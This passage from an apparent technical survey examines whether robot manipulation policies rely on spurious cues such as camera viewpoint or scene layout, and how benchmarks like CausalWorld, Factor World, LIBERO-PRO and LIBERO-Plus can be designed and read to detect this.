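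In both cases, the viewpoint shows only which dataset the episode came from, which is exactly one bit of information. With eight positions in total, however, the policy needs three bits to find the object. Diversity therefore makes the cue insufficient, though still accurate.

Xing and colleagues give a second formula for datasets that overlap, which implies that the correlation disappears once both datasets contain the same positions and viewpoints. That is true if both use each value equally often, but not in general. Suppose the first dataset has the object on the left in 90% of episodes and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%, while the second has the same proportions for the right-hand position and the right camera. Both datasets contain every combination, but in the pooled data the object is on the left in 82% of left-camera episodes, compared with 50% of all episodes.

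The bookshelf robot described earlier, from the 2025 work on CUPID (a method for selecting demonstrations), is a real example. Its demonstrations paired both motions with both background colours, but in lopsided proportions, and the robot still relied on the colour to select a motion.

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and had a robot arm put a bowl on a red plate. One training dataset paired a range of camera angles with some starting positions of the bowl, and the other paired a different range with other positions. The test combined camera angles from one dataset with bowl positions from the other. People watched videos of the robot and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly followed the cue from the camera angle, 0 if it tried to do the right task, and 0.5 if it hesitated or reached somewhere between the two.

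Xing and colleagues found that all three policies they tested relied less on viewpoint when each dataset covered a wider range of viewpoints, or when the datasets' ranges were closer together. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the right task. The researchers deliberately chose the range of settings in which each policy's behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how much diversity a new robot would need.

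More variety sometimes hurt performance. In one test, the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with each of ten tasks given its own. Each viewpoint then identified a single task, and one VLA's success on the crossed pairings fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues also tried to break the link on a real robot arm without recording new demonstrations. They used a model that generates new views of a scene to redraw every training image from the other camera's viewpoint. The average shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15, and success rose from 0.2 to 0.55. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras worked better and removed the shortcut completely.

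In another real-world test, the training images always showed the banana from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon from the right camera without the tablecloth. Each training episode had only one fruit on the table, so the robot didn't need to read the instruction. When both fruits were present at the test, the shortcut score was 0.8. It fell to 0.25 after software swapped the fruits in the training images and put the original fruit back elsewhere in the picture. Putting the original fruit back may matter as much as the swap, because it gave the robot its first examples of having to choose between two fruits. The test shows that the robot ignored the instruction, but it can't separate the effects of the camera and the tablecloth, which always changed together.

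### Camera view against command

Kim and colleagues (September 2026) used the LIBERO design to evaluate a method called DILL. They trained policies on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views.

DILL trains one video encoder to give similar outputs for the same clip when its viewpoint or appearance changes, and a second to give similar outputs for different clips with the same viewpoint and appearance. The robot policy learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames and chooses its actions partly from that prediction. With the views exchanged, DILL completed the commanded task 58% of the time, compared with 0% for the base policy described earlier. Its shortcut score was 0.05, compared with 0.73 for the base policy.

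This design reverses the cue and records which task the robot does instead, so the results are evidence of whether the policy relies on the cue. The test views lay at the edges of the ranges used in training, so unfamiliar images probably don't explain the base policy's behaviour. The reason for DILL's improvement is less certain, because its encoders had trained on many videos with altered viewpoints and the base policy had not. On LIBERO-Plus, a suite of visual changes, a base policy with the same extra data still did much worse than DILL, which suggests that the data alone don't account for the gain.

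### When the robot packs the wrong item

In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted how often a robot packed an item that the instruction did not name, though they planted no misleading cue in the training data. The two-armed robot had to pack groceries into two boxes. They trained one policy on standard demonstrations and another on what they call β-Data. To collect β-Data, one person operates the robot while a second disrupts the task, for instance by taking an item back out of the box or changing the instruction, and the operator carries on from there.

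When told to pack a stuffed yak, the policy trained on standard demonstrations packed a bag of chips in 11 of 20 trials. This policy and the β-Data policy then practised on the real robot and trained further on their own successful attempts. After this practice, the standard policy knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in six of those it then packed the chewing gum, which it had not been told to pack. The β-Data policy packed an item it had not been told to pack in three of 20 trials before practice and in none afterwards.

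Kshitiz and colleagues attribute the errors to spurious aspects of the scene. The counts show that the first policy often failed to follow the instruction, but not what it followed instead. The bag of chips may have been easier to grasp, or demonstrators may usually have packed it at that stage. The robot may have turned to the gum after a failed grasp. The researchers also show that when the instruction named the yak, the first policy's attention was spread out, while the β-Data policy's attention was on the yak. This fits their explanation but doesn't identify a cue. Swapping the yak and the chips while keeping the instruction the same would show whether the robot was going to a familiar place or to a particular object.

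β-Data could help for the same reason that a third object helped in the experiment by Xing and colleagues. If the second person changes the instruction halfway through, similar scenes lead to different targets, and the scene no longer predicts what to pack. But β-Data also contains many more recoveries from failed grasps, and the trials do not separate the two explanations.

### How the designs differ

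Three choices determine what these experiments can show: how closely the cue matches the right action in training, how easy the relevant feature is to use, and what happens to the cue during testing.

| Experiment | Cue and right action in training | Relevant feature | Cue at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action (de Haan and colleagues) | Usually match | Harder to read than the cue in the Atari games | The policy's own actions break the match |
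| Lift (Ding and colleagues) | Colour always matches position | A number, like the cue | Reversed |
| LIBERO viewpoints (Xing and colleagues) | Adjustable | Visible bowl, and an instruction for two of the three policies | Swapped |
| Exchanged views (Kim and colleagues) | Each view has its own group of tasks | Instruction and scene | Swapped |
| Bookshelf | Match more often than not | Visible arrangement of books | Held at one value |
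| Groceries (Kshitiz and colleagues) | Unknown | Instruction | Unchanged |

If following the cue always works in training, as in CoinRun, a failure shows only which of two equally good rules the policy learned. A cue that sometimes fails is a stricter test of whether the policy will rely on it, because doing so makes the policy perform worse in training. If the cue is the previous action, it fails whenever the expert switches to a different action. These moments may be few, so they add little to the average error, but a policy that gets them wrong can't play the game.

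How easily a network can use a feature matters because networks tend to learn the more prominent feature first. Xing and colleagues show this for a linear model whose weights start at zero, where the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to that feature's covariance with the action. If two viewpoints are ten times as far apart in the input as two instructions, and both predict the action equally well, the first step changes the viewpoint's weight ten times as much as the instruction's. In OXE, the images from different datasets are further apart than the instructions.

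A policy may also follow the viewpoint because it can't use the instruction at all. This seems unlikely for the real arm, since the same model followed instructions in most trials after training on the demonstrations with a third object.

Reversing a cue lowers a policy's success rate more than randomizing it does. Suppose a robot chooses between two objects, following the cue in a share r of episodes and otherwise choosing correctly. Its success rate is 1 − r/2 if the cue points to either object at random, and 1 − r if the cue always points to the wrong one. With r = 0.4, the same policy scores 80% on the first test and 60% on the second. Results from blanking out the cue are harder to interpret, because the policy may freeze or choose arbitrarily when given an image unlike any in training.

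## What do manipulation suites with adjustable variables measure?

These suites mostly measure whether a robot can still do a task after something in it has changed, and only some of the changes are irrelevant to the right action. The clearest evidence that policies rely on misleading cues came from two suites that build on a training set containing such cues by accident. None of the suites below deliberately adds misleading cues to its standard training.

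### CausalWorld's robot, blocks and settings

CausalWorld, the simulator from Ahmed and colleagues, models the TriFinger, an open-source robot with three fingers that costs about $5,000 to build. The robot has to move blocks until they fill a goal shape, and it has ten seconds per block. The simplest of the eight task families is pushing one block to a spot on the floor, and one of the hardest is building a structure when only its bottom and top layers are specified. The score is the share of the goal shape's volume that the blocks fill, from 0 to 1.

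Most variables have two ranges, A for training and B for testing under unfamiliar conditions:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block edge length | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Block's starting distance from the centre | 0–11 cm | 11–15 cm |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gravity | 7–10 m/s² | 4–7 m/s² |
| Each colour channel (0 to 1) | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 |

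The benchmark has 12 test protocols. Each one specifies which variables change at the start of every episode and which range the new values come from, while all other variables keep their default values. He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, list them:

| Protocol | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | A |
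| P1, P2 | Block mass | A, B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
| P4 | Block's starting pose (position and orientation) | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Starting and goal poses | B |
| P7, P8 | Both poses and mass | A, B |
| P9 | Both poses, mass and floor friction | B |
| P10, P11 | Everything | A, B |

To run P2 on the pushing task, an experimenter first trains a policy with the default block and then stops learning. In each of 200 test episodes, the simulator draws a block mass between 45 and 100 g and measures the block's overlap with the goal at the last step. If the block fills the goal in 120 episodes and half of it in the other 80, the score is (120 × 1 + 80 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.8. Subtracting this from the P0 score gives the loss due to heavier blocks.

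### What the CausalWorld baselines learned

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 policies, using three algorithms, four tasks, three training regimes and five random seeds. The first regime changed nothing between episodes, the second changed the goal's pose, and the third changed every variable within range A. The policies learned the tasks with one block, but only with a hand-designed reward that also gave credit for partial progress. None learned to stack two blocks. When every variable changed at once, policies rarely learned anything, even after 100 million steps.

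On the pushing task, policies trained without variation did well on P0 and on P4, where the block starts in new places. Ahmed and colleagues suggest they did well on P4 because they had already moved the block to many places while exploring. These policies did poorly on P5, which moves the goal, but policies trained with varying goals handled it well.

He and colleagues added a learned summary of the scene's physical properties to the policy's input. Their policy matched or beat three simpler versions on 10 of the 12 pushing protocols. All four versions did worse when the block's starting pose changed, although Ahmed and colleagues had found that such changes did fairly little harm within range A.

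Wang and Jin (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, tried to train a pushing policy from camera images. They tested several kinds of vision network, and all failed, perhaps because the fingers take up so little of the image. They then used the simulator's numerical values for joint angles and the blocks' positions, sizes and velocities.

### What is causal about CausalWorld?

The word "causal" refers to the experimenter's ability to intervene on any of the exposed variables. Ahmed and colleagues hope the simulator will also help research on learning causal graphs, but the score depends only on where the blocks end up, so a policy can score perfectly without representing what causes what.

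The standard training doesn't introduce a misleading correlation either. Variables keep their default values or change at random, so none predicts another. Colour changes only in P10 and P11, where everything else changes too. A policy that receives the list of numbers gets no information about colour, so its standard scores provide no evidence about reliance on colour.

The software can be used to build a cue-conflict test. An experimenter could make heavy blocks dark and light blocks pale during training, then swap the colours for the test. A policy that pushed heavy, pale blocks too gently would be relying on colour. The policy's observations would have to include colour, either in images or as an extra number in its list of inputs.

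### Why block colour and block mass test different things

If the block changes colour, the robot should do exactly what it did before. If the block becomes heavier, the robot may have to push harder or grip differently. Let x stand for everything else that matters to the task, c for colour, m for mass and π* for the best policy. Then

π*(a | x, c) = π*(a | x), but in general π*(a | x, m) ≠ π*(a | x).

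A policy that fails after a colour change is responding to something it should ignore. Failure after a change in mass is harder to interpret. The policy may not respond to mass, which matters to the task, or it may never have learned the necessary movement. The task may also have become too hard for any policy.

Some tests change features that are irrelevant to the task, such as colour, and others change relevant ones, such as mass. Averaging the two kinds of score hides which kind of change a policy handles poorly. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 with new colours and 0.3 with new masses, while another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but only the second does poorly when an irrelevant feature changes.

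### Factor World: the same paper on the wall and on the table

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, introduced Factor World, which adds 11 adjustable factors to 19 simulated tasks. They trained policies by behaviour cloning on three of the tasks and tested them on 100 new values of one factor at a time. They also tested a physical robot that had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations and had to pick up a named object from a counter:

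| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| New table surface | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper for the background and the table. It lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points on the background and 39 on the table, so the pattern alone can't explain the drop. The training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables, which may be why changing the background had a much smaller effect. The percentages fit 24 or 36 attempts per factor, which is so few that the order of lighting and surrounding objects could be due to chance.

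In the simulated tasks, new table positions caused about as large a gap as new table textures. A new texture doesn't change the correct movement, but a lower or more distant table requires a different reach, so similar gaps can reflect quite different weaknesses. The texture gap also isn't evidence that the policies relied on texture as a cue, because the texture carried no information about where to reach.

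The largest gap fell from 0.4 to less than 0.1 when the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100. For 16 of 21 pairs of factors, changing both did about as much harm as changing only the more harmful one (within 6%).

### LIBERO-PRO: when the test repeats the training tasks

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, has become the most common test for VLAs. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by replaying memorised movements.

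LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, or the task itself. These are the average success rates for LIBERO's Goal suite, with 50 episodes per task:

| Policy | Original | Object appearance | Positions | Wording | Surroundings | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 96% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 94% | 0% | 93% | 39% | 0% |
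| π0.5 | 97% | 97% | 38% | 97% | 46% | 0% |

π0.5 averages 38% success with new positions, but its task-by-task scores on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* are between 88% and 98% on four tasks and zero on the other six. Results also vary between suites. New surroundings hardly affected OpenVLA on the Goal suite but reduced its success rate to zero on every task in the Object suite, where the robot puts groceries in a basket.

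Zhou and colleagues looked at the robot's movements to find out what the policies were doing. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It also made the same movement when the instruction was "xxx", and nearly the same one when the target had moved or was missing.

An object's usual position is a spurious feature, like the coin's position in CoinRun. A success rate of zero after the object moves doesn't prove that the policy relied on the old position, because a robot that reaches for the moved object but fails to grasp it also scores zero. The unchanged movements are better evidence that the policy memorised a place, although Zhou and colleagues give examples of them without counting how often they occurred.

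### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The researchers generated 14,000 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks and removed those that all or most of the models they tried had solved, which left 10,030. This selection could have made the benchmark unfairly hard for those models, but it changed the score of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, by no more than about five points in any category.

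These are the success rates, in percent, of five policies. OFT is OpenVLA-OFT, and "OFT, one camera" is a version without the camera on the robot's wrist. The total covers all 10,030 tasks.

| Policy | Original | Total | Light | Background | Language | Layout | Noise | Camera | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
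| OFT, one camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 49.9 | 10.4 | 38.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 21.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 |

The external camera can move by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. The wrist camera does not move, which probably explains much of the difference between the two versions of OFT. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both views black, success fell to nearly zero, so policies can't reach these scores without camera input.

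Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its total rose from 67.9% (for a version trained on all four suites together) to 79.5%, and its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. The camera angles in the new training data differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so the result shows only that the policy can learn to handle views close to those it was trained on.

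### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

The layout category includes both extra objects on the table, which are irrelevant to the task, and a new target position, which requires a different movement. Extra objects made little difference to five of the ten policies, but moving the target sharply lowered success. As in LIBERO-PRO, this suggests that the policies had partly memorised positions.

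Rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes did, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies weren't using it. With a blank instruction, OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they kept the scene but named a different target, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

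The strongest evidence of cue reliance in LIBERO-Plus comes from a test that isn't part of the benchmark's score. It is a cue-conflict test because each scene in the Object suite is paired with one task in training, so a policy can work out what to do from the scene alone.

The policies don't ignore language everywhere. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction shows which task to do. Rewording the instruction reduced OFT's success to 53% there, compared with 80% to 99% on the other suites. Goal was also the worst suite for six of the other nine policies. Policies seem to learn to use the instruction when training requires it. However, Fei and colleagues report that the blank instruction caused a significant drop only on the Long suite, which has multi-step tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal results, because a blank instruction should have left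 OFT unable to tell the Goal tasks apart.

LIBERO-PRO found that rewording instructions caused almost no loss in performance on the Goal suite, but its changes were milder than those in LIBERO-Plus. For example, LIBERO-PRO replaced "pick up" with "grab", while one LIBERO-Plus instruction called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

### Do the changes compound?

Fei and colleagues also tested OFT on pairs of changes. It succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a new background, 57.3% with a new camera view and 37.7% with both. Their measure of interaction compares these rates with success in the original scene:

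(success with both) × (success with neither) − (success with the first only) × (success with the second only)

To test whether two changes interact, Fei and colleagues multiply a policy's success rate under both changes by its original success rate, then subtract the product of its success rates under each change alone. Their published formula also divides by a positive number, which doesn't affect the sign. The result would be zero if each change removed a fixed share of the successes. For OFT, whose original success rate was 97.1%, the result is 0.377 × 0.971 − 0.8575 × 0.573 ≈ −0.13, so the two changes together did more harm than their separate effects predict. Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction for 12 of 15 pairs of changes.

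In Factor World, by contrast, most pairs of changes hurt performance no more than the more harmful change did alone, possibly because those policies had trained in varied environments, while OFT had trained in LIBERO's nearly constant ones. The suites also use different tasks and strengths of change, so training one kind of policy in both varied and nearly constant environments would test this explanation better.

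### Which scores bear on spurious features?

It is hard to tell whether changing the viewpoint or blurring the image tests for reliance on spurious features. The correct movement stays the same, but the policy has to process the image differently, and a strong blur can hide information that any policy would need.

| Suite | Right action stays the same | Image is harder to read | Right action may change |
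|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Colours | None in the 12 protocols | Mass, size, friction, gravity, poses, goal shape |
| Factor World | Textures, lighting, background, surrounding objects | Camera position | Table and object positions, object size and shape, arm's starting pose |
| LIBERO-PRO | Object colour and texture, surroundings, wording | None | Object size, positions, new tasks |
| LIBERO-Plus | Light, background, extra objects, wording | Camera, noise | Target's pose, robot's starting pose |

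Manipulation suites with adjustable variables measure a policy's sensitivity to irrelevant features when changing a variable leaves the correct action the same. If the change may require a different action, they mainly measure general competence.

Policies can rank differently on a benchmark's total score than on the tasks that change only the light or the background. On LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST has a higher total than π0 (61.6% against 53.6%), but π0 succeeds in 83% of the light and background tasks and π0-FAST in 73%. These tasks make up just 22% of the benchmark, and π0-FAST's large lead on camera changes outweighs π0's lead on them.

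### LIBERO-Plus scores in late 2026

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 98.2% on the original tasks. Its policy is a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. Its LIBERO-Plus total is about 18 points higher than OFT's in 2025, but success with new backgrounds is nearly the same (94.1% against 93.3%). The largest known improvement is with new starting poses of the arm, where it succeeds 96.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% for OFT. If the total weights each task equally, that category accounts for about 10 of the 18 points. Most of this progress is therefore in competence. Large changes in viewpoint and layout remain difficult.

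A policy can rely less on one cue and still be more sensitive to other irrelevant changes. DILL, the method from Kim and colleagues, almost stopped following the camera view in their swap test. It averages 69.1% on the camera, light, background and noise categories, compared with 57.7% for the one-camera version of OFT. But with new backgrounds, DILL scores 70.0% and OFT 93.6%. Part of this difference comes from DILL's lower success on the original tasks, 81.6% compared with 95.3%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer extension of LIBERO, accounts for such differences by measuring each policy's change from its own performance in unaltered scenes. Measured this way, DILL still loses more with new backgrounds, 11.6 points compared with 1.7 for OFT.

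Published totals also differ in how much of the benchmark they cover. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of 1,506 tasks, 15% of the benchmark, with one attempt at each. At a success rate of 80%, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points in either direction, as large as the lead that *ΔWAM* reports on the benchmark. Comparing two policies task by task can be more informative. On the camera tasks in that sample, one version of the new method solved 71 that its baseline failed and failed only 9 that the baseline solved.

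## When does a benchmark score show reliance on a spurious feature?

A lower score shows that a policy relied on a spurious feature only if the experimenter has ruled out the other ways changing that feature could cause failures. The experimenter can't do this from the success rate alone.

Psychologists face a similar problem with traits like intelligence, which a test can measure only indirectly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained a term that a committee on test standards had recently introduced. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning and write the inference as

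M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The recommended procedure is to state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In the cup-and-mat example, M(F) is a fall in success after the blue mat moves from the red cup to the green one, I is the claim that the policy was following the mat, and A is the assumption that nothing else caused the fall.

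### Other explanations for a lower score

At least five other things could lower the robot's score:

| Possible cause | What might happen when the mat moves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | The network has never seen the red cup on bare wood, so the arm moves erratically | Remove the mat altogether, so that the image is still new but no cue points to the green cup |
| Harder task | The cup slides on bare wood | Have a scripted controller that knows the exact positions lift the cup from both surfaces |
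| Hidden object | The mat's raised edge blocks the camera's view of a cup | Train a second policy on the new scenes and see whether it succeeds |
| Lack of competence | The robot rarely lifts the red cup even in ordinary trials | Measure success in ordinary trials first |
| Chance or floor effects | The robot picks a cup at random, or already scores too low to lose much | Test a policy that can't see the cups or the mat |

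Researchers sometimes skip these checks. In *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a change in brightness cut the success rates of two VLAs by 48% and 75%. The paper attributes the drops to spurious correlations, but the success rates don't show whether brightness was ever a cue in training.

Comparing actions instead of success rates measures the policy more directly, but it doesn't by itself show reliance on a spurious feature. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) measured how far the predicted actions shifted when only the background texture changed. Across 13 versions of a policy, those with smaller shifts succeeded more often with new backgrounds (r = −0.972), which is strong evidence that sensitivity to the background is associated with failure. But it isn't evidence that the policy relies on the background as a cue, because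 the measure records only the size of the shift and not its direction.

Failures of execution are common too. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested robot policies on 50 simulated tasks with new objects, instructions and distractors. A fine-tuned π0 brought its gripper close to the right object in 84.5% of episodes, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%, so in most of its failures the robot had approached the right object. The approach rate is generous because it also counts a gripper that passes the right object on its way to another. When the tasks combined distractors with instructions that required common sense, the approach rate fell to 38.9%, so many of those failures involved the choice of object.

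An experimenter can also design the test so that poor execution is unlikely to explain a low score. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used only objects, places and movements that had occurred in training, and gave the robot two objects to choose from, so guessing would succeed about half the time. In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. In the test, the red object was at the top. GR00T-N1.6, a VLA that had followed "top" and "bottom" perfectly, grasped the correct object in 5% of trials, and the arm's recorded path went down when the instruction contained "red".

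Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. In the same test, π0.5 chose correctly in 70% of trials for "red" and 35% for "blue", and it often stopped moving. The researchers suggest that the word and the image prompted opposite movements, which cancelled out. Another model, Being-H0.5, scored 95% and 45%. It often just grasped the upper object, so its average of 70% doesn't show moderate understanding.

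Even when a spurious feature causes a failure, it's easy to blame the wrong feature. *CUPID* (2025), the source of the bookshelf experiment, also tried an existing method that trains classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones. The classifiers apparently singled out the book stacked on top, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the white background that had prompted the wrong pull.

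### A worked example with two policies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two policies are each tested in 100 normal trials, with the blue mat under the red cup, and 100 conflict trials, with the mat under the green cup. The instruction is always to lift the red cup.

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trials: lifts the red cup | 92 | 92 |
| Conflict trials: lifts the red cup | 30 | 30 |
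| Conflict trials: lifts the green cup on the blue mat | 60 | 5 |
| Conflict trials: lifts neither cup | 10 | 65 |

Policy B's 65 failures to lift a cup are all drops. Both policies have a generalisation gap of 92 − 30 = 62 percentage points. Among the conflict trials in which the robot completed a choice by lifting a cup, the share that followed the mat is

- Policy A: 60 / (60 + 30) = 60/90 ≈ 67%
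- Policy B: 5 / (5 + 30) = 5/35 ≈ 14%

An owner can use the gap to predict how much worse the robot will do if someone moves the mats, and the gap is the same for both policies. The cue-following rate helps an engineer decide what to fix. Policy A needs training data in which the cup and the mat appear apart, while policy B may need a better grip on bare wood.

A robot with a weak grip can have a large gap even if it ignores the mat. The gap therefore lacks discriminant validity, which requires that a test's scores not correlate with measures of unrelated constructs (*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, 2025).

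The cue-following rate can also mislead. A third policy might lift the green cup twice, lift the red cup once and fail in the other 97 trials. Its rate would be 2/3, the same as policy A's, even though it rarely lifts either cup. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this objection to a standard test of whether image classifiers prefer shape or texture in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A classifier that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. They recommend reporting sensitivity to each cue alongside the preference. For the cup test, that means also reporting the number of wrong-cup lifts out of all 100 trials, which is 60, 5 and 2 for the three policies.

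Measuring cue reliance also requires the rate of wrong-cup lifts in the normal trials. If policies A and B each lifted the green cup in 2 of those 100 trials, moving the mat raised the rate by 58 percentage points for A and 3 for B.

Policy B's result also depends on which cup it dropped. If all 65 drops were of the red cup, it chose the green cup in only 5 of 100 trials. If they were all of the green cup, it chose the green cup in 70 trials, possibly going to the mat more often than policy A did. The count of completed lifts doesn't show which cup the policy chose in the trials where it dropped one, so the experimenter should record which cup the gripper first closes on, whether or not the lift succeeds.

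### Does losing a conflict mean that the policy needs the cue?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a conflict test measures preference rather than reliance. A network may favour a cue in a conflict because it's conspicuous, even if the network could do without it. They measure reliance by suppressing one kind of feature at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. A standard image classifier kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Conflict tests had suggested that such networks depend mainly on texture.

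Some researchers use "reliance" to mean how much a network needs a feature, not how strongly the feature influences it. Suppose policy A still lifts the red cup in 90 of 100 trials when there is no mat. The policy doesn't need the mat, but it is misled whenever the mat is under the wrong cup. Suppressing a feature by shuffling the photograph also brings back the problem of unfamiliar images, because a shuffled photograph doesn't resemble anything in the training set.

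Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that conflict tests also require both cues to be recognisable. In the standard set of conflict images, classifiers that could choose any label identified the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Many of those images can't show which cue a network relies on more, because the network recognises neither. For the robot, trials with only one cue present would show whether it can use each cue.

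### Two cues can produce the same wrong movement

A coded error shows where the arm went, but more than one cue may have led it there. LIBERO-PRO had shown that VLAs tend to reach for an object's old position. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency by swapping the requested object with another one and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always closed it at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the requested object at its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

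The policy could have used either the familiar scene or the object's name to select a memorized location, since both were associated with the same place. To separate these cues, Zhang, Li and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place that the original task required, so they were relying on the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes. They used the instruction to select a memorized location instead of finding the object in the image.

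In π0.5, the instruction can influence the actions directly or through the parts of the network that represent the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues then blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object. For this experiment they excluded closes at a location that another task had used in training, because the shortcut might have produced those by luck. This exclusion reduced the original count from 42 to 29.

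| Condition | Closes on the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The fall to zero could partly reflect general damage from blocking a route. The rise to 64 is stronger evidence, because damage would normally make a robot perform worse. It suggests that the network could often locate the object but that the direct route steered the arm back to the old place. π0 behaved much like π0.5 in the original test, but blocking either route did not make it reach the moved object. Similar errors can therefore come from a policy that can't find the object and from one that finds it but follows something else.

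Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave robots new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and measured how often they touched the object in the instruction and the object from the original task. π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% of episodes and the original one in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. A policy can touch both objects in one episode, and π0 must have done so in one group of tasks, where its two rates add up to 108%. Recording only the first time the gripper closes avoids this double counting.

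They also removed the original task's object from the scene. Averaged over three VLAs, contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The original object had evidently been drawing the robots away from the instructed one. But OpenVLA-OFT still touched the instructed object in only 31.9% of these episodes, up from 6.8%, so the misleading object explains only some of its failures.

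### What a steady score can hide

If success doesn't change when an irrelevant feature changes, the policy may be ignoring that feature, as it should. But a policy is supposed to use its instructions, so high success after rewording may mean either that it follows both wordings or that it ignores the instructions entirely.

Fang, Feng and colleagues tested this by removing the instruction completely. These are the success rates on the original LIBERO tasks:

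| Model | With instructions | Without instructions | Without instructions, Goal suite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without instructions as with them (98.2% against 98.4%), and Fei and colleagues had found the same. It would therefore get an excellent robustness score on a test that only reworded that suite's instructions. On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, two of the models scored about 10% without instructions, which is what a policy would score if it always performed the same task. Fei and colleagues, however, had reported no significant drop on that suite.

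Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions and tested it on 24 humanoid-robot tasks from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. The VLA succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions.

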